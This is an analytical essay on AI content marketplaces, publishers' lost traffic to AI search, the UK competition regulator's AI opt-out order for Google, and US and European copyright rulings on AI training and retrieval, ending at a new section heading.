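Startups opened the first AI content marketplaces, but Cloudflare and Microsoft now run their own, and Radsch expects companies of that size to end up in control. She says this puts publishers in a double bind. AI products take readers away from publishers' sites, so publishers need licence fees to replace the lost income, and those fees increasingly pass through the companies whose products took the readers. If she is right, the companies that cause the loss also decide how much of it publishers recover.

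There is good evidence that AI products take readers from publishers, at least in Google's case. It is less obvious that publishers need licence fees, since a newspaper can also charge its readers. In her paper on Cloudflare, Radsch replies that paywalls limit a publisher's reach, often don't sustain it, and make reliable information a luxury good. The claim that the fees pass through these companies' marketplaces is the weakest for now, and the double bind is partly a forecast, because most known payments still come from direct deals, many of them with OpenAI.

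### Which companies fit the pattern

In her Brookings article, Radsch writes that Google and Microsoft "occupy both ends of the value chain simultaneously". But the two companies are in quite different positions, as are Amazon and Cloudflare.

| Company | Takes readers from publishers | Buys content | Runs a marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, from some publishers | Not among those Radsch names |
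| Microsoft | Yes, on a small scale | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Little | Yes | Reportedly preparing to |
| Cloudflare | No | No | Yes |

Google does most of the damage to publishers' traffic. It also pays some publishers, but as a customer, through its own contracts and trials. Microsoft is closer to Radsch's description of a company on both sides of the trade. Some months after Cloudflare announced pay per crawl, Microsoft began piloting its Publisher Content Marketplace with selected American publishers. Its chatbot, Copilot, gives the marketplace a customer from the start. But Microsoft can't have taken many readers from publishers, because it never sent them many. Google handles more than 90 percent of searches in the UK, according to the Competition and Markets Authority.

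Amazon buys journalism from the New York Times and Reach, and its cloud business rents computing power to other AI developers. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that she understood Amazon was also entering the marketplace business. Ground News' *Inside the AI content marketplace boom*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, also names Amazon alongside Microsoft. But newspapers never relied on Amazon for readers as they did on Google.

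The double bind does not apply to Cloudflare. It has no search engine or chatbot that competes with newspapers for readers, and if it takes a commission, it earns more when publishers do. Radsch is concerned that a fifth of web traffic passes through Cloudflare's network and that, by a figure she cites, it has 82 percent of the market for protecting websites from bots and attacks. Any default it chooses therefore becomes a rule for millions of sites. She calls this "private rule-making", though she also credits Cloudflare with doing in weeks what policymakers had debated for years.

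So no company yet both takes much of publishers' traffic and runs a marketplace. Google caused most of the loss but doesn't run a marketplace, and the companies that do caused little of it. The double bind would become literal if Google opened a marketplace or Copilot gained a large share of search. A looser version already holds, in which publishers lose income to a few very large companies and have to look to a few, not necessarily the same ones, to replace it.

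### Standards, data and scale

Radsch names three sources of control that do not depend on exclusive contracts.

One problem is that standards can be hard to leave. AI systems need content in a consistent format, with machine-readable terms and a way to verify who is asking for it. Suppose the small-town newspaper adapts its site to one company's system, which most AI buyers also use. If a better system then appeared, the newspaper would find no buyers there. Radsch adds that whoever sets the standard can shut out publishers without the technical skill to meet it, most of them small. Tim Buttle made a similar complaint to the Reuters Institute, saying that publishers are fragmented while the buyers are "a handful of players with endless resources" who can shape the market in their own interests.

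There is little sign of lock-in so far. Price describes a market with no consensus on valuation, attribution, access or compensation. Cloudflare began replacing pay per crawl after a year, which would have been harder if thousands of companies had built their businesses around it. This helps explain why Radsch wants legislators to act early, but it also means they would choose rules before anyone knows which ones work.

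The owner of a marketplace has an advantage in every negotiation because it has more data than the publishers. A newspaper knows only its own prices and sales, while Microsoft can see those of every publisher in its marketplace and how useful each article was to Copilot. Microsoft could use this data to work out the lowest price that publishers of a given kind will accept. Nobody has shown that it does this, but publishers would have no way to tell if it did.

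*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) explains in more detail how data becomes market power. It distinguishes between the data a company holds, its power to decide who else may use data, and the new data people generate by using its products. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 platforms, so it can use what it learns on one to improve AI on the others. For example, it trains models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms. Reddit's contract with Google shows how a licence can extend this power. Google gets a regular supply of fresh posts, and Radsch says the deal also makes Reddit a customer of Google by tying it to Google's cloud AI service.

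Economists disagree about how long such advantages last. Radsch cites work by Abbott and Marar, who argue that companies can often replace one source of data with another, which limits concentration. She replies that dominance is more likely when a product learns both from each user's own behaviour and from everyone else's, as a search engine or chatbot can.

Scale matters partly because a large company such as Microsoft can run a marketplace at a loss for years, while a startup has to persuade investors that it will eventually make money. Microsoft can also bring Copilot to the marketplace as a buyer and promise to cover customers' legal costs if a rights holder sues.

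Most of the startups depend on venture capital, and their investors will want to sell at some point. The most likely buyers include the companies that the startups are supposed to protect publishers from. Radsch also sees a danger that investors will stop funding startups once Microsoft and Amazon are in the market. Uncertainty about the copyright lawsuits already makes it harder for the startups to raise money. Her Brookings article gives no example of a large technology company buying one of these marketplaces, so the concern about acquisitions is based mainly on what happened in online advertising.

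### What a publisher can refuse Google

The small-town newspaper can block OpenAI's crawlers and lose very few readers. It can't do the same with Google, because Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search and AI Overviews. A separate control, Google-Extended, lets publishers keep their pages out of the training of models outside search, such as the Gemini chatbot, but it does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. Radsch's claim that publishers could not opt out of these without harming their visibility in search was fair until Google began testing a new control in June 2026.

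Google's free access also makes other companies less willing to pay. Suppose a new AI company answers a million questions a day, uses five pages for each answer and pays a tenth of a cent per page. It would pay $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, while Google can use the same pages in AI Overviews for free. The new company either accepts higher costs than its strongest competitor or looks for a way to avoid paying. If only the new company pays, the market may become more concentrated. As ProMarket explains, a company with richer data and more users can keep improving its product until challengers have little chance of catching up.

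The harder publishers press OpenAI or Perplexity for money, the greater Google's cost advantage, unless publishers can charge Google too.

### What happened in online advertising

Radsch's main evidence that a promising marketplace can end up harming publishers comes from advertising technology (ad tech). In the mid-1990s, DoubleClick pioneered the technology that became automatic auctions of advertising space. These auctions let local newspapers and bloggers sell banner ads to national brands that would never have contacted them directly. Small publishers gained the most because they had no staff to sell online advertising.

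Google bought DoubleClick in 2008. In April 2025, the federal judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of the business, the ad servers that publishers use to manage their advertising space and the exchanges where the auctions take place. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied the two together, so that a publisher who wanted live bids from Google's exchange had to use Google's ad server. She rejected a further claim about the networks that serve advertisers. Radsch describes Google as having come to control the buying and selling of nearly all advertisements in independent online publications, which is broader than the ruling. When The Capitol Forum interviewed Downey in May 2026, she was still guessing how far Brinkema's remedy would go.

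The precedent supports Radsch's argument. An intermediary that helped small publishers became a threat to them under a new owner. Google ran the exchange while selling advertising on its own sites, such as YouTube, much as Microsoft runs a marketplace while building Copilot. The ruling came 17 years after the purchase, a strong reason not to assume that competition law will correct a bad market structure in time.

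The analogy is weaker on prices. Control of the advertising auction matters a great deal because a newspaper can sell each slot only once, but it can sell the same article to every AI company, through every marketplace at once. Advertisers were also numerous and had to pay to appear on a page, whereas there are few large AI companies, and many of them can still copy the page for free. For publishers, a high commission is a less urgent problem than the shortage of paying buyers. Radsch partly accepts this, since her first recommendation in the Cloudflare paper is that authorities act against concentrated buyers.

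### Courts and regulators outside the UK

American courts have so far done little about Google's link between search and AI. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search. In his remedy decision of September 2025, he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. But he did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying other companies to make Google their default search engine. He also declined to order Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that judges are "really worried about breaking the internet", and that Mehta probably wanted to stay out of the debate over AI innovation.

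In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse. *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), from the Chinese technology site CBINEWS, adds that the case covers Google's use of creators' YouTube videos to train AI, and suggests that Google's new opt-out could help it answer the Commission's concerns. But an opt-out would not settle whether Google pays publishers appropriately.

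In April 2026, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reopened an older case about Google's use of news and extended it to AI Overviews. Montoya reports that dozens of news and civil society organisations, including her own institute, had responded to a public call for evidence. Brazil's Congress was also preparing to vote on a bill that would give CADE new powers over large technology companies.

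### The UK's opt-out duty

The UK has gone furthest. In October 2025, the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose rules on the company without first proving that it broke the law. On 3 June 2026, the CMA used that power to order Google to offer an opt-out from AI features in search, which the CMA called a world first.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let any publisher withhold its pages from both the training and the grounding of Google's AI, inside and outside search. Google may not punish a publisher for opting out, for example by ranking it lower in the ordinary results, or get round the opt-out by obtaining the same pages elsewhere. It must also give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, and take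 reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately. Most of these duties came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out the reasoning and records the changes Google and the publishers wanted. Google objected that page-by-page control would require constant recrawling and produce a confusing service. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling would be needed and noted that Google already offers similar control for other purposes. Google also complained that the rules could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The CMA replied that the rules address Google's power in search, which those rivals do not have.

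Google objected to separate controls for training and grounding in its products outside search. It argued that a publisher could allow grounding, to keep its visits, while refusing the training that makes the product possible, which Google called free-riding. Radsch also reasons from retrieval's dependence on training, but concludes that AI companies are the ones getting something for free. The CMA did not require separate controls, because it saw no evidence that its aims depended on them.

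Publishers lost other arguments too. Many wanted to refuse AI Overviews and AI Mode separately, fearing they would have to accept AI Mode to stay in the more prominent Overviews, but the CMA thought more controls would make the system too complicated. After a publisher opts out, Google may still use open-source datasets that contain the publisher's pages, and it does not have to remove anything its models have already learned. The duty covers only AI output shown to people in the UK.

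The largest dispute was about crawlers. The News/Media Alliance argued that Google should have to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that publishers could block the AI one. Google called this an extreme remedy, and Microsoft told the CMA it would be disproportionate. The CMA decided that better controls would achieve the same aim at a lower cost. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler of that size would add a small load to each of an enormous number of sites.

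The CMA expects publishers to have a stronger bargaining position because they can opt out, but it did not set a price or order Google to negotiate one. Google could respond by paying for content it would otherwise lose. Whether that works depends on what Google loses when a particular publisher opts out. If a newspaper withholds its report of a national election, Google can write the Overview from a dozen other reports. The newspaper loses its link in the Overview, which still appears above its ordinary search result. If the small-town newspaper withholds the only report of the school board vote, Google has nothing to summarise, and readers have to click through to the newspaper's report.

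Page-by-page control should therefore be the most useful part of the order, because a publisher could withhold its exclusive stories from Google and leave the rest available. But another site could rewrite an exclusive and let Google use that version. A large group of publishers acting together would have more leverage than one publisher, because Google would lose the substitutes too.

Two academics, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, warned the CMA that an opt-out would not work. They argued that European Union copyright law already gave press publishers a right to refuse or demand a fee, and that Google's stronger bargaining position undermined it. They preferred compulsory licensing. In March, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) criticised the CMA's wider package for doing little to help rival search engines reach users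 or obtain data. As long as Google has nine-tenths of searches, publishers will bargain with it from a weak position, with or without an opt-out. The CMA has said that it will monitor whether publishers are paid fairly and may propose further measures.

Google started testing its new control with some UK websites in June and promised to extend it worldwide. It also said that opting out would not affect a site's ranking outside its AI features, according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*. Montoya criticises the control for bundling several AI products into a single choice. Two weeks after the opt-out order, the CMA added a duty to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) extends that duty to AI features, so it may also limit Google's freedom to favour some publishers in those features.

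### Meta's commercial terms

In October 2026, Meta announced that it would use any content that business accounts shared on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp to develop its AI business. News publishers have business accounts, and Montoya links to a Nieman Lab article in which legal experts said the terms would also let Meta scrape news sites. A newspaper would have had to accept the terms or give up its audience on Meta's services. The terms might also have given Meta free use of the kind of material it pays News Corp up to $50 million a year to use.

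Publishers in many countries objected and asked regulators to step in. They obtained a court injunction in Norway, and a halt in Brazil followed. The CMA opened an investigation into whether the terms broke competition law. In November, Meta postponed the change indefinitely and promised to consult news publishers before going further.

Meta's position is closer to Google's in search, where a company uses its control of an audience to obtain content for AI. It does not fit Radsch's definition of the double bind, because Meta does not run a content marketplace. The dispute shows that terms like Meta's can be stopped within weeks, whereas the ad tech case took many years. One probable reason is that Meta had only announced its change, so a court could preserve the existing arrangement. When the CMA acted on AI Overviews, they had been running for two years and Google had built much of its search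 service around them. Meta may return with a milder version of its terms. According to Radsch, when Meta began training AI on Europeans' posts, it offered them an opt-out only after a backlash and legal complaints.

### Could rival marketplaces discipline one another?

Publishers can already avoid Cloudflare's commission by selling elsewhere, and Radsch accepts that rivals could partly limit Cloudflare's power. But she notes that publishers lost billions even though Google competes with Facebook and Amazon for advertising.

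Others have argued that such fears about technology platforms are exaggerated. *Monopoly Myths* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes large platforms as companies that grow by attracting users and investing heavily in research, rather than restricting supply as a lazy monopolist would. A Competition Policy International article (2021) argues that a company which both runs a marketplace and sells in it could not extract high fees from other sellers, even if many customers used only that marketplace. Both predate AI content marketplaces and the American court rulings against Google in search and ad tech. But the point about fees may well apply to Microsoft, because it wants good content for Copilot and a high commission would drive publishers away.

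However, a low commission does not guarantee publishers a good price. If an independent marketplace sells a page for one cent and keeps 30 percent, the newspaper gets 0.7 cents. If Microsoft charges no commission but pays only 0.5 cents, the newspaper gets less. An independent marketplace that relies on commission earns more when prices rise, but a marketplace owner that is also a large buyer benefits from low prices.

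Competition between marketplaces also helps publishers only if buyers can move between them. A newspaper can join five marketplaces at little cost, but if Copilot buys only through Microsoft's, the newspaper can sell to Copilot only there. Each large AI company that bought this way could set the terms for its own purchases, however many marketplaces there were. Publishers would be better protected if Copilot also bought through TollBit or Cloudflare, because Microsoft would then have to match the terms offered there.

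## Training, retrieval and what copyright law requires payment for

The small-town newspaper will mostly be selling AI companies the right to retrieve its articles, whichever marketplace it joins. AI companies seldom pay for text they have already used in training. Radsch and Montoya think publishers who accept this give up much of the value of their work. Whether AI companies owe anything for training depends on copyright law, and US courts have not settled the question.

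### Why past training goes unpaid

A newspaper can charge an AI company for new stories because it can block the company's crawler, leaving the company to pay or do without them. It doesn't have that leverage over stories already used to train a model, because it can't remove them from the finished model.

Many publishers also expect to lose in court. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that they assume AI companies will plead fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and will prolong the cases for years. The publishers would rather concentrate on retrieval. AI companies have their own reason to keep training out of contracts. The blog post points out that a company cannot easily argue in court that training needs no licence while it helps to build a market in training licences.

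AI companies sometimes pay to train on published work. Many of the direct deals on Kelly's list still cover training, and book authors have won a large settlement from Anthropic. But a publisher with neither a deal nor a lawsuit gets nothing when its work is used for training.

### Should a fee for retrieval cover training?

In her Brookings article, Radsch describes training and retrieval as "layers of the same value stack" and calls charging for only one of them a "category error." She is right that retrieval depends on a trained model.

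That doesn't mean the price of retrieval should include training. A baker needs an oven as well as flour, but doesn't pay the miller for the oven. Radsch would reply that publishers helped to build the model. As a group they did, but a model trained without the small-town newspaper would write about the school board just as fluently. The company that retrieves the newspaper's story may not have trained the model either. If a search startup uses a model that Meta trained and released, adding a training charge to each retrieval would make the startup pay for Meta's copying.

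Her argument works better as advice about contracts. Developers keep training new models, so publishers can still sell the right to use their work in future training. A newspaper that licenses retrieval should state in the contract whether the AI company may also train on the pages it fetches. Otherwise the newspaper may give away future training rights, the only training rights it can still sell.

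### What journalism contributes, and whether that yields a price

Radsch first examined journalism's value to AI in a 2024 brief, *What is the Value of Journalism to AI?*. The brief distinguishes three stages at which AI companies use news: building a model, improving it with further training, and running applications such as AI search. She later lists five things journalism contributes to AI: training material, language and reasoning ability, factual grounding, up-to-date information, and what she calls civic legitimacy, roughly the credibility an answer gains from a trusted source.

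These are all reasons to pay, but the price also depends on what the AI company would lose without a particular publisher and what it could use instead. Language ability is very valuable in a model, but any large collection of well-edited text can supply it, so no single newspaper can charge much for it. Facts can be harder to replace. If only one newspaper covered the school board, an AI company could measure how often its answers about the town were wrong without that newspaper. It could also test how much the newspaper's credibility matters to users by showing its name to some and hiding it from others. But only the AI company can run these tests, so Radsch's complaint about who holds the data applies here too.

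The few numbers in the brief show that the framework is far from producing a price. Radsch divides the $60 million a year Google pays Reddit by Reddit's 50 million daily users and gets about 83 cents per user, but those figures give $1.20. Even when calculated correctly, a price per Reddit user is little help in valuing a news article.

Her figures on the cost of answers are more useful because they suggest an upper limit on content fees. She cites an estimate that a ChatGPT query cost 0.36 cents to run, and another that Google would need to keep the cost of an AI search well below half a cent. That would leave at most 0.14 cents for all the sources of an answer, or about 0.03 cents a page if the system used five pages. Even on the most favourable assumptions, the newspaper needed 0.1 cents a page to replace its lost advertising income. Computing costs have since fallen, which should leave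 more for content fees, but publishers would need to know the income and cost of each answer to say how much more.

Retrieval creates demand for older material as well as breaking news, which favours publishers with archives. According to the brief, the licensing startup Miso.ai reported that 80 percent of its answers relied on material more than 30 days old.

### The four factors of fair use

An AI company that copies an article without permission can defend itself in an American court by showing that the copying was fair use. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, sets out the Copyright Act's four factors for deciding whether a use is fair. Judges weigh them together, and no single factor decides the case.

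1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, which has a new purpose and does not simply replace the original, counts in its favour.
2. The nature of the work. The law protects a novel more strongly than a factual news report.
3. How much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

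An AI company that trains on the school board story would argue that it built a general writing tool rather than a rival newspaper, that the story is factual, and that users never see the copy. The newspaper would answer that the company copied the whole article for profit. The argument about licensing usually falls under the fourth factor.

On the Capitol Forum call, Radsch said the fourth fair use factor is roughly whether a market exists, and that the new marketplaces prove one does. Under the statute, though, courts consider how the copying affects the market. The marketplaces matter because they let publishers claim a specific harm, the loss of licence fees they would otherwise have earned.

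### When does a lost licence fee count as harm?

Suppose a newspaper offers a training licence for $1,000 a year, and an AI company trains on its archive without paying. The newspaper has lost $1,000 only if the company needed a licence, which is the question the court has to decide. If lost fees always counted as market harm, any copyright owner could defeat fair use by setting a price, and a novelist could charge a critic for quoting two lines.

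If courts ignored lost fees altogether, companies that copy without paying could prevent a market from forming and then argue that there was no market to harm.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose precedents bind the judge in the Times's case, dealt with this in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles although a clearing house sold licences for such copies. The court counted the lost fees as harm, but only because the licensing market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court added that a copyright owner can't claim lost fees for a transformative use, even if other people pay for similar uses.

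Together, these rulings make the marketplaces weaker evidence than Radsch suggests. If training is transformative, a market in training licences may not count against fair use. The marketplaces mostly sell retrieval licences, and a market in those probably does count if retrieval is not transformative. Publishers that license only retrieval also create no evidence of a market for training, which is a legal reason to take Radsch's objection seriously.

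### American rulings on training

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use, which went against the AI company. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, many of them based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to be a direct competitor.

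Both sides in the wider dispute see the ruling as important. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. But Ross's product only found passages in existing judgments and wrote nothing new, so a chatbot that can also draft emails and write code has a much better claim to a different purpose.

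Two federal judges in California ruled on chatbot training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was a separate use and was not fair. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the authors had presented little evidence of harm. He thought developers would generally have to pay, because AI could flood the market with competing books and leave people with less reason to write. Lawyers call this theory market dilution.

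The trial judges also disagreed about lost licence fees. Stephanos Bibas, who heard Ross's case before the appeal, counted the effect on a potential market for training data, but Alsup and Chhabria refused to. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross's payment to a third party, after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, showed that such a market existed. Ross replied that nobody else had used headnotes to train AI.

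| Case | Result on training | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Not fair use | Upheld by the Third Circuit in September 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair use, but the pirated library was not | Settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Fair use on the evidence the authors gave | Other claims still open in July |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | No ruling yet | Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial |

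Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a developing consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. That helps AI companies on the first fair use factor, but *Kadrey* shows that they could still lose on the fourth.

### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis calls the largest known copyright payout in American history. That is about $3,100 per title for nearly half a million titles, before lawyers' fees.

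Anthropic's payment of $3,100 per book was for piracy, not for the right to train on the book. It had downloaded millions of books from illegal online libraries. After Alsup's ruling, it faced a trial over those copies, with statutory damages of at least $750 per title and up to $150,000 if a jury found the infringement wilful. Alsup had also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, so it could have avoided the $3,100 payment by buying a copy of each book.

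The settlement covered Anthropic's past conduct towards the listed books. It left the company free to rely on fair use for future training, and it did not release claims about Claude's output. It does not bind OpenAI, Google or any other developer. Because there was no appeal, Alsup's reasoning on training remains the opinion of one trial judge.

The settlement gives small-town newspapers little to bargain with. Most newspapers publish their articles openly on the web, where a crawler can copy them without using a pirate library. The settlement also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. An American newspaper has to register an article before it can sue over it, and it usually can't claim statutory damages for infringement that began before registration. Without statutory damages, it would have to prove how much money it lost from the copying of a few stories, which could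 easily be less than the cost of a lawyer.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein is now hearing its case together with those of the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis. In April 2025, he allowed much of the case to proceed, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). In August 2026, he stopped the Times and the regional newspapers from adding broader claims about Microsoft's role in training, according to Whitford's *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (2026).

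On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers count 10.8 million copied works. On 23 October they urged him to reject the fair use defence. In early November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that he had not yet ruled.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends training separately from Browse, ChatGPT's retrieval service, so Stein could rule differently on each. If he ruled that training was fair use and retrieval was not, the law would match how the market already sets prices.

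If OpenAI won its copyright case against The New York Times, a newspaper could still block crawlers and charge for access, as marketplaces do now, although it would have a weaker claim against companies that got past the block. The effect on retrieval might therefore be smaller than Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) suggests when it describes an OpenAI victory as a massive blow to publishers' control over their content.

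### The case for training without payment

OpenAI mainly argues that a model takes only facts, grammar and style from the articles, and that nobody owns these. Its lawyers also argue that users almost never see the articles themselves. In a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's expert found 24 that reproduced any of the publishers' works word for word. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates. But most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with news, so the rate among those that do would be more useful. The count also excludes close paraphrase.

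OpenAI adds that most of the Times's articles in the case are too old to lose many readers to a chatbot. Two-thirds date from before 1981. OpenAI's expert economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared people's browsing before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect on visits to the publishers' sites. He was working for OpenAI, and much of the traffic evidence is confidential. But his finding is compatible with Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which measured the effect of Google's AI Overviews rather than ChatGPT.

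The Department of Justice supports OpenAI on training, which it compares to Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. She didn't owe him a fee for everything she later wrote. The comparison is fair in that learning a style is not infringement, but it fails on scale because Didion could not produce millions of pieces a day for other people. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria made a similar objection to Alsup's comparison of training with teaching schoolchildren to write.

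The department argues that if training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and most of the money would go to old media companies with huge archives. This economic argument deserves more attention, and Radsch can't easily dismiss it because she also worries about small AI developers and small publishers. Sag, who argues that licensing cannot work at the scale of training, is among those who filed briefs supporting OpenAI.

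Market dilution is the best answer to all this, but it fits news less well than novels. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can write another without retrieving anything, but even a model trained on every newspaper in the country has to retrieve somebody's story to report what the school board did last night.

### Why retrieval may be different

When ChatGPT fetches the school board story, it makes a new copy to answer a question that the story itself answers, so the copy's purpose is much closer to the newspaper's own. There is also a market in which AI companies pay for this use. In a brief that Rijo describes, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

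An earlier case from the same New York court helps publishers here. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a judge ruled that a news monitoring service could not claim fair use when it crawled news sites and sent its customers excerpts. But those excerpts kept the original wording, while ChatGPT usually paraphrases.

OpenAI relies heavily on that difference. It argues that Browse extracts facts from several pages, limits how many words it takes from any one source, and links to its sources. It also says more than 96 percent of the alleged copies were only short search results from Microsoft's Bing. It answers the claim of lost readers with the 2015 Google Books case, in which the Second Circuit held that copyright does not protect against losing a sale because a reader found a fact in a search snippet.

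Copyright does not protect facts, so the best evidence of harm could be legally irrelevant. Agarwal and Sen showed that people click less when an AI Overview has already answered them. If they only wanted a fact, such as how the board voted, the newspaper's loss may not count under the fourth fair use factor. Radsch objects that many facts would never have become known if a journalist had not paid to collect them. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), holding that effort alone does not earn copyright protection. Her objection is a good reason to change the law, but judges applying the current law may well reject it.

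Publishers have a stronger claim when an AI answer follows an article's structure and phrasing closely enough to replace it. In November 2025, another judge in New York allowed a group of publishers to pursue this claim against the AI company Cohere. The judge found only that the claim was plausible, so the publishers still have to prove it.

As a fallback, OpenAI argues that publishers gave implied permission if they knew about its crawler and did not block it. The Times waited nearly a year to block it. That inference might be reasonable for a company with a large technical staff, but it is harsher on a local newspaper that had never heard of the crawler. According to Sookman, Stein ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that ignoring a publisher's robots.txt file does not count as breaking through a technical barrier, which American law prohibits separately. A publisher could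 still use the file to show that it had not consented.

### Europe allows commercial training unless publishers object

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, although Radsch said on the call that it does not. Article 3 covers scientific research by universities, libraries and similar institutions. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

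The EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A company that trains on a Danish newspaper's articles needs permission if the newspaper has made a reservation. Otherwise, the newspaper may get nothing. An American publisher has no equivalent right to refuse and has to wait for a judge to weigh the four factors.

The Munich Regional Court limited the exception in November 2025, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court ruled that the models contained copies of the lyrics in their parameters. It accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes to analyse text, but held that it does not cover works the model has memorised. It also held OpenAI, not its users,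 responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

This was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal, and it helps songwriters more than local newspapers. Famous lyrics appear on thousands of websites, so they recur many times in a model's training data. A newspaper would have to show that the model had memorised the school board story, but that story may have appeared only once, so the model probably hadn't memorised it.

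### Is every use of a model a new infringement?

American copyright claims generally expire after three years. Radsch argues that an AI system might commit another violation "every time an inference system re-pings an underlying model", meaning whenever it uses the model to produce an answer. If she is right, a publisher could still sue over a model whose training ended more than three years ago.

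The Supreme Court accepted part of this reasoning in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), when it held that each new infringing act starts its own three-year period for suing. But Radsch would have to show that answering a question is such an act. Copyright law gives owners control over particular acts, such as copying, adapting or distributing a work, but not over every benefit someone gets from an earlier copy.

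She could try to show that the model contains a copy of the article, as the Munich court found for song lyrics. In 2024, a California judge let artists pursue a similar claim against the makers of an image generator, without deciding whether it was true. The High Court in London rejected the idea in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), finding that Stability's image model did not store the photographs used to train it.

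Even if a model contains a copy of a work, using the model does not necessarily make another. A company loads the model into a server's memory once and then uses it to answer thousands of questions. The copying happens when the company installs the model on a new server. Radsch's theory would therefore have to depend on new installations, or on answers that reproduce protected wording. Claims over such answers already exist, but they don't cover other answers. A claim over retrieval doesn't depend on the theory, because each new fetch makes a new copy of the page.

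No American court appears to have accepted that every use of a model is a new infringement. Judge Alsup came close to rejecting that idea in *Bartz*, where he wrote that charging for a book each time someone later drew on it would be "unthinkable". The Department of Justice has quoted that passage to Judge Stein.

The theory would also bring in less money than one might expect, because American statutory damages are calculated per work, no matter how many times the work is used.

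Publishers have better ways around the three-year limit. In New York, the period normally starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it. Stein relied on this rule in 2025 when he refused to dismiss claims about training more than three years before the lawsuits. A publisher that first learned of the copying from the Times's lawsuit in December 2023 may have only until December 2026 to sue over models trained before that lawsuit. But copying the articles again to train a new model is a new act with its own three-year period. Radsch's theory would matter mainly for old models still in use, and there are fewer of those each year because developers now replace their models so often.

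## Whether unpaid use of content degrades AI systems

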